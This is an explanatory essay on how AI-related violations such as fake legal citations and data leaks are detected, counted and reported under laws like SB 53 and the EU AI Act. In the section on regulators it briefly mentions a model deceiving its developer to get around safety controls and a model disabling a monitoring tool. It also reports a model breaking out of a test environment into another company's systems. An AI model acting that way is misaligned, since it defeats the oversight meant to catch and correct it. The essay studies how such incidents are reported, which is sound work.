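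Software could do more of the checking. Liu and colleagues inserted errors into excerpts from old legal briefs and asked AI agents to find them. Nearly all the agents caught more than 80% of the nonexistent cases. GPT-5 also caught 83% of the passages that misdescribed a real case, but only 53% of the wrong page references, partly because free databases often lack page numbers. But only 41% of the passages it flagged contained a planted error, even though half of the excerpts had one. In ordinary filings, where errors should be rarer, an even larger share of the flags would be wrong. A clerk needs only a few minutes to dismiss a false alarm about whether a case exists, but a lawyer has to review one about what a case means.

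### What the court figures leave out

An error enters Charlotin's database only if somebody notices it, a court discusses it in writing, and the decision reaches Charlotin. Many errors don't meet all three conditions. If a judge ignores a fake citation without mentioning it, for example, there is no written record to collect. The Volokh Conspiracy's *11 Court Opinions in the Last 30 Days Mention AI-Hallucinated Material* (2025) points out that most US cases take place in state trial courts, whose opinions rarely appear in the legal database Westlaw.

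Charlotin himself thinks there aren't that many cases, all things considered. Clio's *AI Hallucinations in Legal Filings* counts one documented case for every 41,000 US court cases. Clio, which sells software to lawyers, notes that this figure includes only the fakes that somebody caught and divides them by all court cases, including those in which nobody used AI. If lawyers had used AI in 5% of court cases, the figure would be about one in 2,000 of those, still not counting undetected fakes.

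The figures are also a poor guide to who is most likely to break the rules. In October 2026, Vaquill (2026), which sells legal data, counted 885 US entries involving people who represented themselves and 587 involving lawyers. *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026) classified 64 of 100 entries as involving people without a lawyer and 18 as involving lawyers. People without lawyers may make more mistakes, since they often can't afford a legal database. But they may also file more documents with AI's help, or their opponents may check their citations more carefully. Lee warns that the UK figures do not establish error rates for either group.

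Pfefferkorn found that 90% of the firms in the 114 US cases were solo practices or had at most 25 lawyers. Small firms may check less, or they may just handle more of the cases in which such errors come to light.

### Collections built from news reports

Broader collections cover all kinds of harm from AI. The AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative, accepts submissions from anyone. A submission usually links to a published article, and editors decide whether the article describes an incident and group it with others about the same event. The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, automates much of this work. Its software scans news from around the world, uses AI models to pick out stories about harm or potential harm, and groups them by event.

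Both collections depend heavily on the press. For example, they could not have included the reported ChatGPT uploads by CISA's acting head until Politico wrote about them, months after the agency's own alerts had gone off. Most leaks involve less prominent people, and a reporter may never hear of them. Reporters would also have little reason to cover an employee's hidden use of AI to write an acceptable memo.

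The number of entries is roughly:

violations × fraction detected × fraction reported in the press × fraction the collection picks up

If people commit 10,000 violations in a year, overseers detect 5% of them, and the press reports 2% of those, a database that records every reported case will gain 10 entries. If growing interest in AI leads the press to report 4% the next year, the database will gain 20, even if the number of violations stays the same. The count could also rise because an employer installed better monitoring. Dividing the count by the number of AI users doesn't give the rate of violations, because the fractions detected, reported, and recorded remain unknown.

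These collections are much better for showing that something can happen. A bank that wonders whether a chatbot could invent a refund policy needs only one well-documented example.

### What the law requires people to report

Laws can make reporting less dependent on journalists. The table lists the main reporting duties that apply to AI companies as of December 2026, and an older European rule that covers many leaks.

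| Rule | Who must report | Recipient | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most advanced models | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 1, 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of the most advanced models | An office in the Department of Financial Services | 72 hours | January 1, 2027 |
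| EU AI Act, general-purpose models with systemic risk | Model providers | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay | August 2, 2025 |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | System providers | National authorities | 15 days, with shorter limits for deaths and some other incidents | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028, depending on the system |
| EU data protection law (GDPR) | The organization responsible for the data | National data protection authority | 72 hours | May 25, 2018 |

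The dates for high-risk systems are when the main duties for those systems begin. These were originally August 2026 and August 2027, but an amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed them. The AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models in August 2026. A voluntary code of practice sets more precise reporting deadlines, such as five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure.

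The AI laws mostly cover severe harm. SB 53 requires a company to report a "critical safety incident", such as death or injury caused by loss of control over a model, or a model deceiving its developer to get around safety controls in a way that shows a much greater risk of catastrophe. The EU's definition of a serious incident includes deaths, serious damage to health or property, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights.

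These laws would hardly ever require a consultant to disclose delivering an unchecked report, or an employee to disclose hiding the use of AI. But European employers must report a leak of customers' personal data unless it is unlikely to put anyone at risk. That rule doesn't cover trade secrets, so a company that leaked only its source code would not have to notify the data protection authority.

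Professional rules fill some of the gaps. US lawyers generally must report another lawyer's serious misconduct if they know about it, but the UIC Law Library notes that they have no duty to investigate every filing by the other side. The duties in the table have the same limitation, because a company can report only what it has discovered.

### Whether the receiving office can judge a report

California's Office of Emergency Services mainly deals with disasters such as wildfires and earthquakes. New York's Department of Financial Services supervises banks and insurers, though it has received reports of cyberattacks from them for years. Neither began as an AI regulator. The EU's AI Office employs technical specialists and can consult a panel of independent scientists, so it is probably best able to judge a complicated report.

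Under SB 53, a report must include the date of the incident, the reasons it qualifies, a short, plain-language description, and whether the company was using the model internally. An emergency official can understand the description but may not be able to tell whether it is complete. If a developer wrote that a model disabled a monitoring tool because of a configuration error, the official would need an expert to determine whether the model had exploited the error deliberately.

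An office without such experts can still ask how the company found the problem and how long it had existed. The answers would show whether the company's own monitoring worked or a customer happened to complain. The office could also compare reports from different companies, since a flaw that looks minor in one report may matter more if three companies have it. SB 53 requires the Office of Emergency Services to publish anonymized summaries every year starting in 2027, which may help others notice such patterns if the summaries contain enough detail.

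The hardest cases are incidents the developer hasn't noticed. SB 53 covers models that deceive their developers, but the more successful the deception, the less likely the developer is to discover and report it. A regulator that receives no reports from a company can't tell whether the company had no incidents or failed to find them. The regulator would know more if the company also had to test its monitoring by staging incidents, as researchers do with seeded defects, and report what fraction it caught.

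Other people may notice an incident before the developer does. An OpenAI model broke out of a test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems, so Hugging Face's logs could also contain evidence. SB 53 lets the public report critical safety incidents and protects some employees who raise concerns. An office that accepts reports from outsiders will need more staff to sort them, since many may be about a chatbot that merely said something alarming.

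A reporting duty can also discourage companies from looking for incidents. A company with good monitoring will have more to report than a careless one, and if regulators or journalists treat the number of reports as a measure of danger, the careful company will look worse. Penalties for late reports don't solve this, because they don't apply to incidents a company never discovers.

### Lessons from aviation and medicine

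Aviation deals with this reluctance by offering people who report some protection from penalties. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential reporting system for the US aviation regulator, the FAA. A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude by mistake can send NASA a report within 10 days, and NASA removes the names before sharing it. If the FAA learns of the violation another way, it can still record the violation, but it normally won't fine the pilot or suspend their license. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

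NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, which NASA doesn't use for enforcement. Some violators may go unpunished, but in exchange they provide information that others might not have. An air traffic controller can see that a plane was at the wrong altitude, but the pilot may be the only one who knows that a confusing display caused the mistake.

An employer could offer similar protection to someone who mistakenly pastes a client's file into a chatbot and reports it within 10 days. The employer could then warn the client and ask the chatbot's provider to delete the file. This offer would work poorly for hidden AI use, since people usually conceal it deliberately.

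Courts also offer leniency for disclosure, but less predictably. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court fined a lawyer $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming, according to Vaquill. A lawyer who finds a fake citation in their own brief therefore has some reason to admit it, though staying silent may still look safer if nobody else has noticed.

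In medicine, reporting systems can miss most of the harm they are meant to capture. *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries that compared the side effects reported to authorities with estimates of how many had occurred. In the median study, 94% went unreported, and half of the studies found between 82% and 98%. For particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

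Multiplying every count by the same number would not correct for underreporting, because the reporting rate varies. If 6% of side effects are reported, 100 reports represent about 1,700 cases. At the two ends of the middle range, 18% and 2%, they represent about 560 and 5,000 cases. Reports of a side effect may also become more common after a newspaper article about it, even if the drug is no more dangerous than before.

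AI-related violations may go unreported at a different rate than drug side effects. A consultant who skips a check or an employee who leaks a file usually has a motive to hide it, whereas doctors have no obvious motive to hide most side effects. But a doctor may not realize that a drug caused a patient's headache, while a consultant knows whether anyone checked the report.

Drug authorities can still learn a great deal from so few reports, because the same side effect occurs in many patients. If a drug causes the same rare reaction in 50 people, and each case has an independent 6% chance of being reported, there is a 95% chance of at least one report and an average of three. Three reports of an unusual liver failure may be enough to start an investigation. A reporting system for AI would be similarly useful for detecting a flaw that affects thousands of customers, but much less useful for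 discovering that one consultant sent one client an unchecked report.

### Using old cases to find new ones

An overseer can learn what to look for from records of past violations. Courts now know that a fake citation may combine a real volume number with an invented case name, and that a lawyer who is asked for a copy of the case may produce a fake copy, so they should look up the case independently. A government department could likewise have a junior employee look up every reference in a consultant's report before paying for it. This would probably have revealed that some papers cited in Deloitte's report didn't exist.

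Lawmakers and professional bodies have begun to draft rules based on this experience. Texas has proposed that anyone who signs a court filing should vouch for its citations, quotations and descriptions of earlier decisions, according to *Commit or Abstain?* (2026). The State Bar of California has proposed requiring lawyers to verify that the authorities they cite exist and are accurate. These rules would make it easier to punish lawyers for skipping a check, but a court would still have to find out that they had skipped it.

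The records also help people build better tools. Liu and colleagues used real court cases to decide which kinds of error to plant in their test. Legal research platforms flag decisions that cite invented authority, as UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) describes. Without a flag, a researcher who searches for a fake case may find its name in a genuine decision and conclude that the case exists.

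Checklists built from old cases become less useful as violators adapt. An overseer who relies only on an old checklist would then find fewer problems and might wrongly conclude that the work had improved.

An incident database also helps little with the first violation of a new kind, because somebody has to notice it before anyone can record it. The airline's lawyers in *Mata* had no database of fake citations to consult in 2023, and they discovered the fakes by trying to read the cases.
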